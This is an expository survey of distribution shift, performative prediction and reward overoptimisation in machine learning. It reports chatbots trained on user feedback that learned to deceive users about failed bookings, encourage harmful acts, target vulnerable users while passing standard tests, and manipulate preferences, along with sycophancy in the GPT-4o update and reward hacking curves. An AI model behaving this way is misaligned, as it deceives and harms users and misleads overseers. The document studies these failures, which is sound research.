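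Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five cooperating learners, one of which switches to defecting. The defector scores 1/2 while the others score 0, so selection copies it over one of them. In the next round the original defector scores −1/2 but the copy scores 1/2, so selection copies it back over the original. They write that the cycle then repeats, which would leave the other three learners cooperating. But by the rewards in the table, defection should die out, because from then on both defectors score −1/2 while the cooperators still score 0.

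A longer horizon can also reveal the incentive without this correlation. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer process that maximised the total reward over each interval, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round.

Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate, sometimes failed even without meta-learning. In 10 of 30 runs the learner mostly cooperated, although the designers had set the weight on future rewards to zero. Such a learner gets 1/2 for its first defection and then −1/2 for each further one, which lowers its estimate for defecting until it goes back to cooperating. Extending the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps didn't remove the behaviour. But Q-learning always learned to defect unless the start was rigged, with cooperation as the initial state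 and one invented memory of a bad result from defecting. The experiment shows that ignoring future rewards doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it doesn't show that such failures are common.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment. With N learners and N copies, learner i spends step t in copy (i + t) mod N. A learner that cooperates loses half a point, and the learner that takes its place in that copy gets the extra point. Selection compares the learners' scores, so cooperating puts a learner at a disadvantage under this scheme.

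This brought undesired behaviour close to the level seen without meta-learning in both tests, except in a population of ten with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Every Q-learning run passed.

It worked much less well in a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type then become more likely to visit, in proportion to their interest in the top article, which changes P(x). They also become slightly more interested in that type of article, which changes P(y|x).

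Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials of 20 recommenders each, with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps. With selection, accuracy rose faster, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

An accurate recommender might change its audience faster anyway, because it shows people more of what they like. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders under selection had caused more shift than the others, but at low accuracy they had caused less. This suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

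Krueger and colleagues built changes in the user population and in user preferences into their simulation. They found that selection can increase these changes, but only when the user types started out about equally common and the population changed faster than its preferences.

Context swapping made little difference to the shift here, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. Each copy of the site develops its own audience, so a recommender that moves between copies keeps serving users for whom different articles are best. A real platform that rotated recommenders between countries or age groups would have the same problem from the first day.

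Research on performative prediction overlaps with much of this work, but Krueger thinks the field has been slow to study the incentive itself, meaning whether a particular training method will produce a learner that shifts its data because it gains by doing so. Krueger also regards auto-induced shift as the broader idea, because it includes systems that don't make predictions. The two approaches also differ on what counts as success, since the performatively optimal learner in the supervised test predicts just above 0.5 for $y_2$, which Krueger and colleagues count as a failure.

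### Chatbots trained on user feedback

A chatbot trained on its users' reactions can get better reactions by making the users easier to please. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for this behaviour in chatbots that are now old, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

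Some simulated users wanted to do something harmful and gave good ratings for encouragement. Within a few rounds the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. It also learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users gave bad ratings when told about an error. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify those users from details of their background and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity then showed no difference from the original model.

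These results show a flawed proxy. The simulated users rated answers the same way throughout, and only the chatbot's behaviour changed. Other results come closer to a profitable shift. In conversations about whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, users who took the risk had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk. When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to get better ratings by changing what users wanted from it. It talked them out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

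Those changes occurred in two-turn conversations between a chatbot and a simulator that the team had set up to reward such changes. They don't show a lasting change in anyone's preferences, or any change in who uses a chatbot. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten turns, where Krueger's account would predict more manipulation, but the training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm.

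Meta has since trained chatbots on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love" reaction, which users give to about one message in 1,000. They trained a reward model to predict it, then trained three chatbots with different weights on this reward. In a live test, the chatbot with the greatest weight received 28% more Love reactions than the one with none. Its tone became more bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Over-optimisation could also produce repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

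People often use the reaction to close a conversation warmly, so these farewells exploited an existing habit. The problem is again the proxy. Some evidence even suggests that users' habits were stable. Across ten other versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in live Love reactions. If each version had greatly altered what its users asked or liked, scores on fixed prompts should have predicted that change less well. But Meta hadn't trained those ten versions directly for Love reactions, so they were less likely to alter users' habits.

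*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in production, reports similar flaws in models of user feedback and advises against optimising them directly. Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer instead, so the reward model scored long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Both biases were in the feedback before any chatbot was optimised against it.

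### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known failure of this kind is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback.

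A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

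OpenAI's explanation therefore describes a flawed proxy. OpenAI doesn't claim that the update changed who used ChatGPT or what they liked, and a few days would have been too short to find out. It does say that more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. This is a change in P(x) that ChatGPT may well have helped cause, but OpenAI gives no indication that training rewarded the model for causing it.

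As a remedy, OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that users enjoy at first but later resent. It could also reveal an incentive that short-term ratings had hidden, because a chatbot would now benefit from making its users easier to satisfy. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) cites research suggesting that optimising for immediate satisfaction can promote dependence. A dependent user might come back every day and appear very satisfied on a long-term measure.

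### A/B tests can select for easier users

Developers can reveal the incentive without changing how they train a model. In an A/B test, they give different models to randomly chosen groups of users and keep the model with the better results. As in population-based training, those results include the effects of each model's earlier behaviour.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which 100 users ask each of two models for a routine email. Both models write a usable draft 90% of the time. The stronger model's drafts are usually excellent, so most of its users come back with something difficult. The weaker model's drafts are mostly generic, and its users stick to routine requests.

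| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Success on difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Requests in the second turn | 80 routine, 10 difficult | 10 routine, 80 difficult |
| Success in the second turn | 83.3% | 72.2% |

The weaker model's success rate on the second turn is 11.1 percentage points higher, although it is no better at anything. Li separates a difference like this into two parts. On the weaker model's mix of requests, the stronger model would succeed 87.8% of the time, 4.4 points more than the weaker one. The harder requests that the stronger model receives then lower its success rate by 15.6 points. A developer who compared the models on the same prompts would choose the stronger one.

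The numbers are invented, so they show only that a changed mix of requests can reverse a ranking. Li cites laboratory experiments and studies of chat records as evidence that real users adapt. In records from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, individual users' prompts changed less than prompts across all users, so a change in who was using it may explain much of the overall shift. Those records don't show that any model gained from the change.

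### Shifts that people want

The shift in Li's example is welcome, since users trust the stronger model with harder work. The collision alarm also changes its own data for the better, by preventing the crashes it predicts. So it isn't always wrong for a learner to cause a shift, or even to profit from one. Krueger and colleagues contrast the alarm with the recommender, whose effect on its audience doesn't serve the goal of predicting existing users' interests.

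Whether a learner will cause the good shift depends on what it is scored on. Suppose a driver has an 80% chance of crashing, and a warning cuts it to 10%. As a prediction of a crash, the warning is wrong 90% of the time. Silence, which amounts to predicting no crash, is wrong 80% of the time. A learner scored on accuracy therefore does better by staying silent, even though the driver is then more likely to crash. It would do better by giving the warning if it were scored on the number of crashes.

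A shift can also do harm without benefiting the learner. Krueger and colleagues cite a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma, because doctors had been treating those patients more aggressively. If a hospital gave these patients less care because of the prediction, it would endanger them and make the model less accurate.

Hiding incentives can remove useful ones along with harmful ones. Context swapping is meant to stop a recommender from gaining when it drives readers away, but it would also stop a tutoring program from gaining when today's lesson makes tomorrow's easier. It also doesn't prevent shifts that happen as a side effect. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding incentives to rewarding a learner for keeping people's preferences fixed, because good arguments and evidence ought to be able to change those preferences.

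*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, proposes a more selective approach. It uses records of past interactions to model how users' preferences change in response to what they see. The model then estimates, before deployment, how a new recommender would change those preferences, so that training can penalise unwanted shifts. Someone still has to decide which shifts are unwanted. The estimates also depend on how users behaved under earlier recommenders, so they are open to the Lucas critique.

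## How this differs from distribution shift in reinforcement learning

Unlike a news recommender, which isn't supposed to change its audience, a reinforcement learning agent is supposed to change its surroundings. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and uses its policy to choose an action. The environment then produces a reward and a new state. After a robot pushes a box, for example, it must deal with the box in its new position. The policy therefore helps determine the state visitation distribution, which is how often the agent reaches each state. When training changes the policy, that distribution changes too, even if the environment works as before.

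Reinforcement learning researchers have used the term "distribution shift" for this change, for gaps in a fixed dataset, and for environments that differ from those in training. On-policy data, which comes from the agent's current behaviour, helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

### Small errors that lead to unfamiliar states

In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits the policy to a record of the states the expert reached and the actions the expert took there. A cloned policy can be accurate in those states and still perform badly, because one wrong action can take it to a state the expert never reached.

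Suppose a driving model trained to imitate an expert has a 1% chance of a wrong action at each step while it is on the road. Its first mistake takes it into a field, where it gets every action wrong. The expert never left the road, so the model's error rate on the expert's recorded driving is still 1%.

| Steps | Mistakes predicted from the record | Average mistakes when driving | Classical upper bound |
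|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

The driver has left the road by step t with probability $1 - 0.99^t$, and the third column is the sum of these probabilities. The last column is the upper bound T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate on the expert's states. The bound holds because the chance of a first mistake is at most Tε, and that mistake can spoil at most T steps.

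Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, take this bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. They note that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T. At 100 steps the bound is uninformative, since the driver can't make more than 100 mistakes. They also cite a milder example from sequence prediction, in which a second mistake can cancel the first. Their formula for that example gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

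### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to add the states that the learner reaches to its training data. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner fits a policy to the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner performs the task with its current policy, so its own mistakes affect which states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action an expert would take there.
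4. The learner adds the labels to all the earlier data, fits a new policy to the whole set and returns to step 2.

In early rounds, the expert can take control part of the time, because a poor first policy may mostly visit states that a better policy would never reach. After the last round, the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The bound for a policy that is accurate on the states it visits depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the learner controls the first few steps of a run and the expert controls the rest, giving the learner one more step changes the cost only if its action differs from the expert's. If the learner's average error rate on the states it visits is ε, handing over all T steps one at a time adds at most uTε to the total cost.

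With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 1, this bound is 1, compared with 100 for cloning. (DAgger's full guarantee adds a constant.) The comparison is too favourable to DAgger, because its 1% error rate is measured on the states the learner reaches, while the clone's is measured on the states the expert reaches. A clone with a 1% error rate on the expert's states may have a far higher one on its own. Also, u can be as large as T. For example, if a car in a field incurs a cost at every remaining step whoever is driving, DAgger's bound is 100 too.

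DAgger also can't guarantee a low ε. Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly T rounds, at least one of the policies has an error rate on its own states close to the lowest that any single policy could have achieved across all the rounds, but that rate may still be high. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise cautions that the improved bounds depend on the error achievable in the states the learner visits.

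A recent robotics experiment isolates the benefit of labelling the learner's own states. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to push objects aside and reach a target while the arm blocked the camera. The expert was another policy that knew every object's position. DAgger succeeded in 87.8% of simulated test scenes and cloning in 66.7%. Each used 26,373 labels, so the gain came from which states the expert labelled. This expert was software that could label any state, but human experts can find it hard to give corrections when control keeps switching, as *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes.

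### Later work on the quadratic bound

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead ask how well a clone performs after n demonstrations, and find that cloning can do much better than the bound suggests. Their method uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the expert's action. The sum of this loss over a run measures how unlikely the policy made the expert's whole sequence of actions.

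Minimising it therefore limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert at any point in the run. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, that chance is at most about ln|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. A departure can lose at most R, the largest possible total reward, so the expected loss is at most about R ln|Π|/n. If the only reward is one point for finishing the task, this bound does not depend on the task's length. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T².

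This doesn't contradict the table, in which the driver has a 63% chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps. If demonstrations could reduce that chance to 1%, the expected loss would be at most 1 even if the first mistake ruined the whole run. Foster and colleagues' result requires the candidate policies to include the expert's and the learner to use one policy throughout. If the learner fits a separate rule for each step, the quadratic growth returns. It can also return if the expert acts partly at random and every step earns a reward. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs didn't make the clone worse relative to the expert.

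Cloning can also do worse than the quadratic bound. A learner can't exactly match continuous actions such as steering angles. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where the effects of a small disturbance die away quickly. In their proof, the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which of two possible systems it is controlling. Doing nothing would be safe in both but wouldn't copy the expert. A smooth, deterministic policy that copies the expert well makes one of them unstable. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid the problem, and so can demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states. The walking robot also had continuous actions, so exponential growth isn't inevitable in practice.

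An unreliable expert is another reason to label the states the learner itself reaches. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who sometimes slips. If the expert slips at 5% of steps, fewer than 1% of 100-step demonstrations contain no slip. The number of demonstrations a learner needs to match the same expert without the slips grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the learner instead performs the task itself and asks the expert what to do at each state, the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially, because a slip in the expert's answer doesn't change which state comes next.

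Sriraman and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the success of on-policy distillation, in which a student language model writes answers and a teacher model gives feedback on each step. When they made the teacher noisier on school mathematics problems, on-policy distillation did much better than training the student on the teacher's answers.

### Overestimated actions in offline reinforcement learning

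Offline reinforcement learning also learns from a fixed record, but it tries to improve on the behaviour in the record. Many methods learn a value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Training moves each estimate towards

$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$,

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the weight on future rewards. The maximum covers every action available in s′, including actions that nobody has ever taken there. The record contains no outcomes for those actions, so an estimate that is much too high can stay that way.

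Suppose an agent makes ten decisions in a row, each with ten possible actions, and γ is 1. One familiar action earns 0 and appears in the record often enough for its estimate to be exact. The other nine never appear in the record, and each would earn −1. Their estimates are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. At each decision, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the nine looks better than the familiar action. The agent expects a total reward of about 5.5 and gets about −7.9, although repeating the familiar action would have earned 0.

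The optimiser's curse occurs here at every decision, and overestimates from later decisions inflate the estimates for earlier ones. Researchers call the underlying mistake extrapolation error, because the value function's estimates go beyond its data. The environment hasn't changed. An agent that could act in it would try one of the nine actions, lose a point and lower its estimate. When the agent can't do that, designers can use the pessimistic methods described earlier, which lower the estimates for rarely tried actions.

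### A new environment and the wrong goal

An agent's environment may also change after training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but usually ran past the coin to the end. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

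The reward was correct, since the agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. But in training, running to the end of the level always earned the coin, so the agent got the same reward whether its goal was the coin or the end of the level. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. Another agent, trained to find a yellow line in a maze, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the way the agent learns.

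Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the kind of shift that exposes this failure. They compare a true goal with a proxy goal, which here means a goal that the agent may end up pursuing, whatever its designers reward. They classify each level, meaning each version of the environment, as follows:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal.
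- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible result on the true goal.

In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The danger is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a mouse looking for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze during training. Suppose results range from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes and 99% of deployment mazes. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average in training, so a training process that stops within 0.01 of the best result may produce it. If heading for the corner lowers the result by more than 0.5 in each maze where the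 cheese is elsewhere, the mouse loses more than 0.49 on average in deployment. They prove that such policies can be nearly optimal in training, but not that training will find them. The CoinRun agent improved when the coin was placed randomly in 2% of training levels, which suggests that training often won't find them.

Their remedy is to train the agent to minimise its worst regret over all the levels, while an adversary looks for the levels where its regret is greatest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. A policy within ε of the best by this standard is also within ε of the best true result on any mix of the same levels. Existing training methods only approximate the standard, and agents trained with them misgeneralised less in tests than ordinarily trained agents but still did so in some cases. Designers also need to be able to build levels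 that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, and to reward the right behaviour in them.

### A stricter definition of shift

Nothing the CoinRun agent did moved the coin, whereas the cloned driver reached the field through its own mistakes. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, would call only the first of these a distributional shift. They write the joint distribution of one step as

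$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s, o)\,p(s' \mid s, a)\,p(r \mid s, a, s')$,

where o is what the agent observes of the state. They identify five generating functions that can change:

- the initial-state distribution, such as where the agent or the coin starts
- the observation mechanism, such as the angle of a camera
- the policy's implementation, such as rounding its numbers to run on cheaper hardware
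- the transition dynamics, such as how obstacles move
- the reward mechanism.

A shift requires a change in at least one of these functions. Obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule keep producing new states, but a shift occurs only if the rule changes. Wibowo and colleagues compare the distributions with the policy's parameters held fixed, so changes caused only by updating them don't count. They therefore class the gap between an offline data set and the learned policy's behaviour as a consequence of learning.

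They aim to make claims of robustness more precise, and the evidence supports separating the five functions. In benchmark results for a simulated robot hand, one method lost about 30% of its performance under a large change of colours and 81% under a large change of camera view. Wibowo and colleagues also changed each function in turn in a simple grid world. DQN, a standard algorithm, recovered best from the change in how obstacles moved, but that same change did the most harm to PPO, another standard algorithm. These results don't settle whether changes that the policy causes should count as shifts, because the researchers deliberately altered one of the five functions in each experiment.

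The cloned driver shows what the strict definition leaves out. The road, the car and the right action in each state are the same in training and in use, yet the driver makes 37 mistakes where the record predicts one. Ross and colleagues want the policy to minimise

$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}[\ell(s, \pi)]$,

where $d_\pi$ is the policy's own state visitation distribution and ℓ is its loss in each state. This average rises whenever the policy spends more time in states where it is inaccurate, whatever we call the change. A robustness test that altered only the five functions could overlook the problem, because the driver fails without any of them changing.

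Wibowo and colleagues accept that definitions based on visited states explain important learning problems, so the dispute is partly about words. But their distinction matters for choosing a remedy. DAgger can pool the labels from every round because the right action in a given state stays the same. If the dynamics or rewards change, some old labels may be wrong, and keeping them could do harm.

The strict definition is harder to apply when people are part of the environment. When the lender published its cut-off, applicants began to split their phone bills, which looks like a change in the mechanism. But a fuller model could include how applicants respond to any rule the lender might publish. That response function would stay the same, and only the lender's policy would change. Wibowo and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in systems with several agents, where the classification depends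 on whether one models a single agent or all of them together.

### When the environment responds to the policy

Performative reinforcement learning extends performative prediction to sequences of decisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the transition dynamics and rewards stay the same when the policy changes. In performative reinforcement learning, they depend on the deployed policy π and are written $P_\pi(s' \mid s, a)$ and $r_\pi(s, a)$. The same action in the same state can have different results under different policies because other people or systems adapt to the policy.

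Let V(π′; π) be the average total reward that policy π′ would earn in the environment that forms after π is deployed. Stable and optimal policies are then the counterparts of the stable and optimal models in performative prediction:

$\pi_S \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \pi_S)$, $\qquad \pi_O \in \arg\max_{\pi} V(\pi; \pi)$.

Suppose a delivery firm can send its vans by a main road, which takes 30 minutes, or by a back road, which takes 20 minutes when the firm doesn't use it. Local drivers copy the firm's routes over the following weeks, so if the firm sends a share q of its vans by the back road, that route eventually takes 20 + 20q minutes.

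A firm that always moves all its vans to the faster route will keep switching. When every van takes the back road, the trip takes 40 minutes, so the firm moves them all to the main road. The back road then clears, and the firm moves them back. Sending half of the vans each way is stable because both routes then take 30 minutes, but this is no faster on average than never using the back road. The best policy is to send a quarter of the vans by the back road, which then takes 25 minutes and brings the average down to 28.75.

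Journey times recorded under the stable policy wouldn't reveal this, because they are the same on both roads. Other drivers react to the firm's habits over several weeks, so no single journey shows the effect. If they reacted to each van as it turned, their reaction would be part of the ordinary transition dynamics, and the agent could learn it by trial and error. An algorithm that compared results across deployments could find the better policy. In a news recommender, the same kind of algorithm could find a policy that scores better by driving some readers away.

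The table compares these cases with those from earlier sections. The world's mechanism includes the people in it and how a task starts, but not the learner's policy.

| Case | What moves | Who or what moves it | Does the world's mechanism change? | Does on-policy data help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning an expert | The states the learner reaches | The learner's own mistakes | No | Yes, if an expert can label those states |
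| Offline reinforcement learning | The actions the agent chooses and the states they lead to | The search for the highest estimated value | No | Yes, if the agent can safely try the actions |
| Searching for high scores on a fixed proxy | The designs or answers selected | The optimiser | No | Yes, if someone can measure their true quality |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The mix of levels | The designer or outside events | Yes, in how levels start | Only if it includes levels that distinguish the goals |
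| New camera or new physics | Observations or transitions | The designer or outside events | Yes | Yes, if the learner collects it after the change |
| Gaming a published rule | People's features, and what those features predict | The people the rule judges | Yes, unless the model includes their responses | Partly, since people can adapt to the new rule |
| Performative reinforcement learning | Transitions and rewards | People or systems adapting to the policy | Yes, unless the model includes their responses | Partly, since retraining may cycle or settle on a worse policy |
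| A recommender that gains from changing its audience | Who visits and what they like | The recommender, through its readers' reactions | Yes, unless the model includes their responses | It improves predictions, but selecting on it can reward the shift |

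## Does distance from the training data predict the damage?

Distance from the training data should predict the damage if optimisation fails by leaving that data, but not reliably if the proxy was already wrong within it. Researchers have tested this mostly on language models, partly because best-of-n sampling lets them calculate the distance exactly.

### How far best-of-n sampling moves a policy

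Rank every answer the base policy might give by its proxy score, and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, so u has density 1. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence from the base policy is therefore

$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln(nu^{n-1})\,du = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$,

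because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n. This gives 1.4 nats at n = 10, 3.6 at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. It is exact if no two answers tie and an upper bound if some do. (A model that always writes the same answer doesn't move at all.)

The divergence formula depends only on n. A proxy that ranks answers perfectly and one that ranks them in reverse both move the policy 3.6 nats at n = 100, so the divergence can't predict damage without some information about the proxy.

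### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes with this distance. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. With this "gold" model they labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

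The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and setting the initial policy's score to 0, they fitted these curves:

$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$, $\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$.

Here α measures the early gain and β measures how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Each method has its own values for both. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

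Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, so the gold score declined more slowly. More data also raised the gold score and reduced the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones didn't help.

These curves are the best evidence that distance predicts damage, but it does so only within a single method. Reinforcement learning took far more divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score and then to lower it. Gao and colleagues explain that a policy can diverge in ways that affect neither score, while a tiny but well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score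 at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the proxy overestimated the gold score by more at the same distance.

Gao and colleagues expect that the decline comes mainly from leaving the proxy's training distribution, because independent, normally distributed errors could slow the gold score's rise but never reverse it. This argument doesn't rule out errors that depend on an answer's quality. Best-of-n also picks only from answers that the base policy wrote. The 90,000 training comparisons contain up to 180,000 such answers. About 180 of them should rank in the top thousandth for their prompts, but only about three in the top 60,000th. Missing data therefore explains a decline at 10 nats better than one that starts before 6.

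### What a gold model can't show

The gold model's scores define quality in these experiments, so they can't be wrong in the way that real labels can. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it were grasping a ball. Experiments with a gold model leave out this gap between what people label as good and what they want. The gold model and its proxies may also share errors, which would hide some of the damage.

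*Correlated Proxies* used a similar setup and avoided training a chatbot directly on the gold model, because enough optimisation could exploit that model too. So a rising gold score is only limited evidence that answers are improving.

### How much distance the data can support

A designer needs to know how far a given amount of data allows a policy to move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive this distance by assuming that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Moving the average of a normal distribution by $m$ requires a KL divergence of at least $m^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats, so a policy $K$ nats from the base can raise its average true reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

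The data set another limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. Even the best of 2M normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$ above the average. If a share p of answers is relevant to any one prompt, the two limits together give

$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$.

Once K passes roughly ln(pM), moving further can't raise the ceiling. Using 500 times as many comparisons raises it by only about 40%.

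To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score at any n up to 8,192. A straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks, and about 95–96% when noise changed a third of the labels. A line in $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the square-root form isn't certain.

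The theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate given the data, so it doesn't overrate the chosen answers on average, and true reward never falls as K grows. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, which widened the proxy's coverage and presumably made it more accurate on familiar answers too.

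### Four outcomes at the same distance

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* sorts the possible curves into four shapes. True reward may improve throughout, rise and then fall ("reward hacking"), fall and then rise ("reward grokking"), or decline from the start. The shape depends on whether true reward rises or falls with the proxy score among the lowest-scoring answers and among the highest-scoring ones.

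Four invented proxies illustrate this. In the first row below, an answer's true reward equals its position u in the proxy's ranking, and in the last row it equals 1 − u. The middle rows use one formula for the bottom 99% of answers and the other for the top 1%.

| The proxy's ranking | n = 1 (0 nats) | n = 10 (1.4 nats) | n = 100 (3.6 nats) | n = 1,000 (5.9 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
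| Correct, but the top 1% are nearly worthless | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Reversed, but the top 1% are nearly perfect | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Reversed throughout | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Going from 1.4 to 3.6 nats costs the second proxy more than half its true reward and more than triples the third's.

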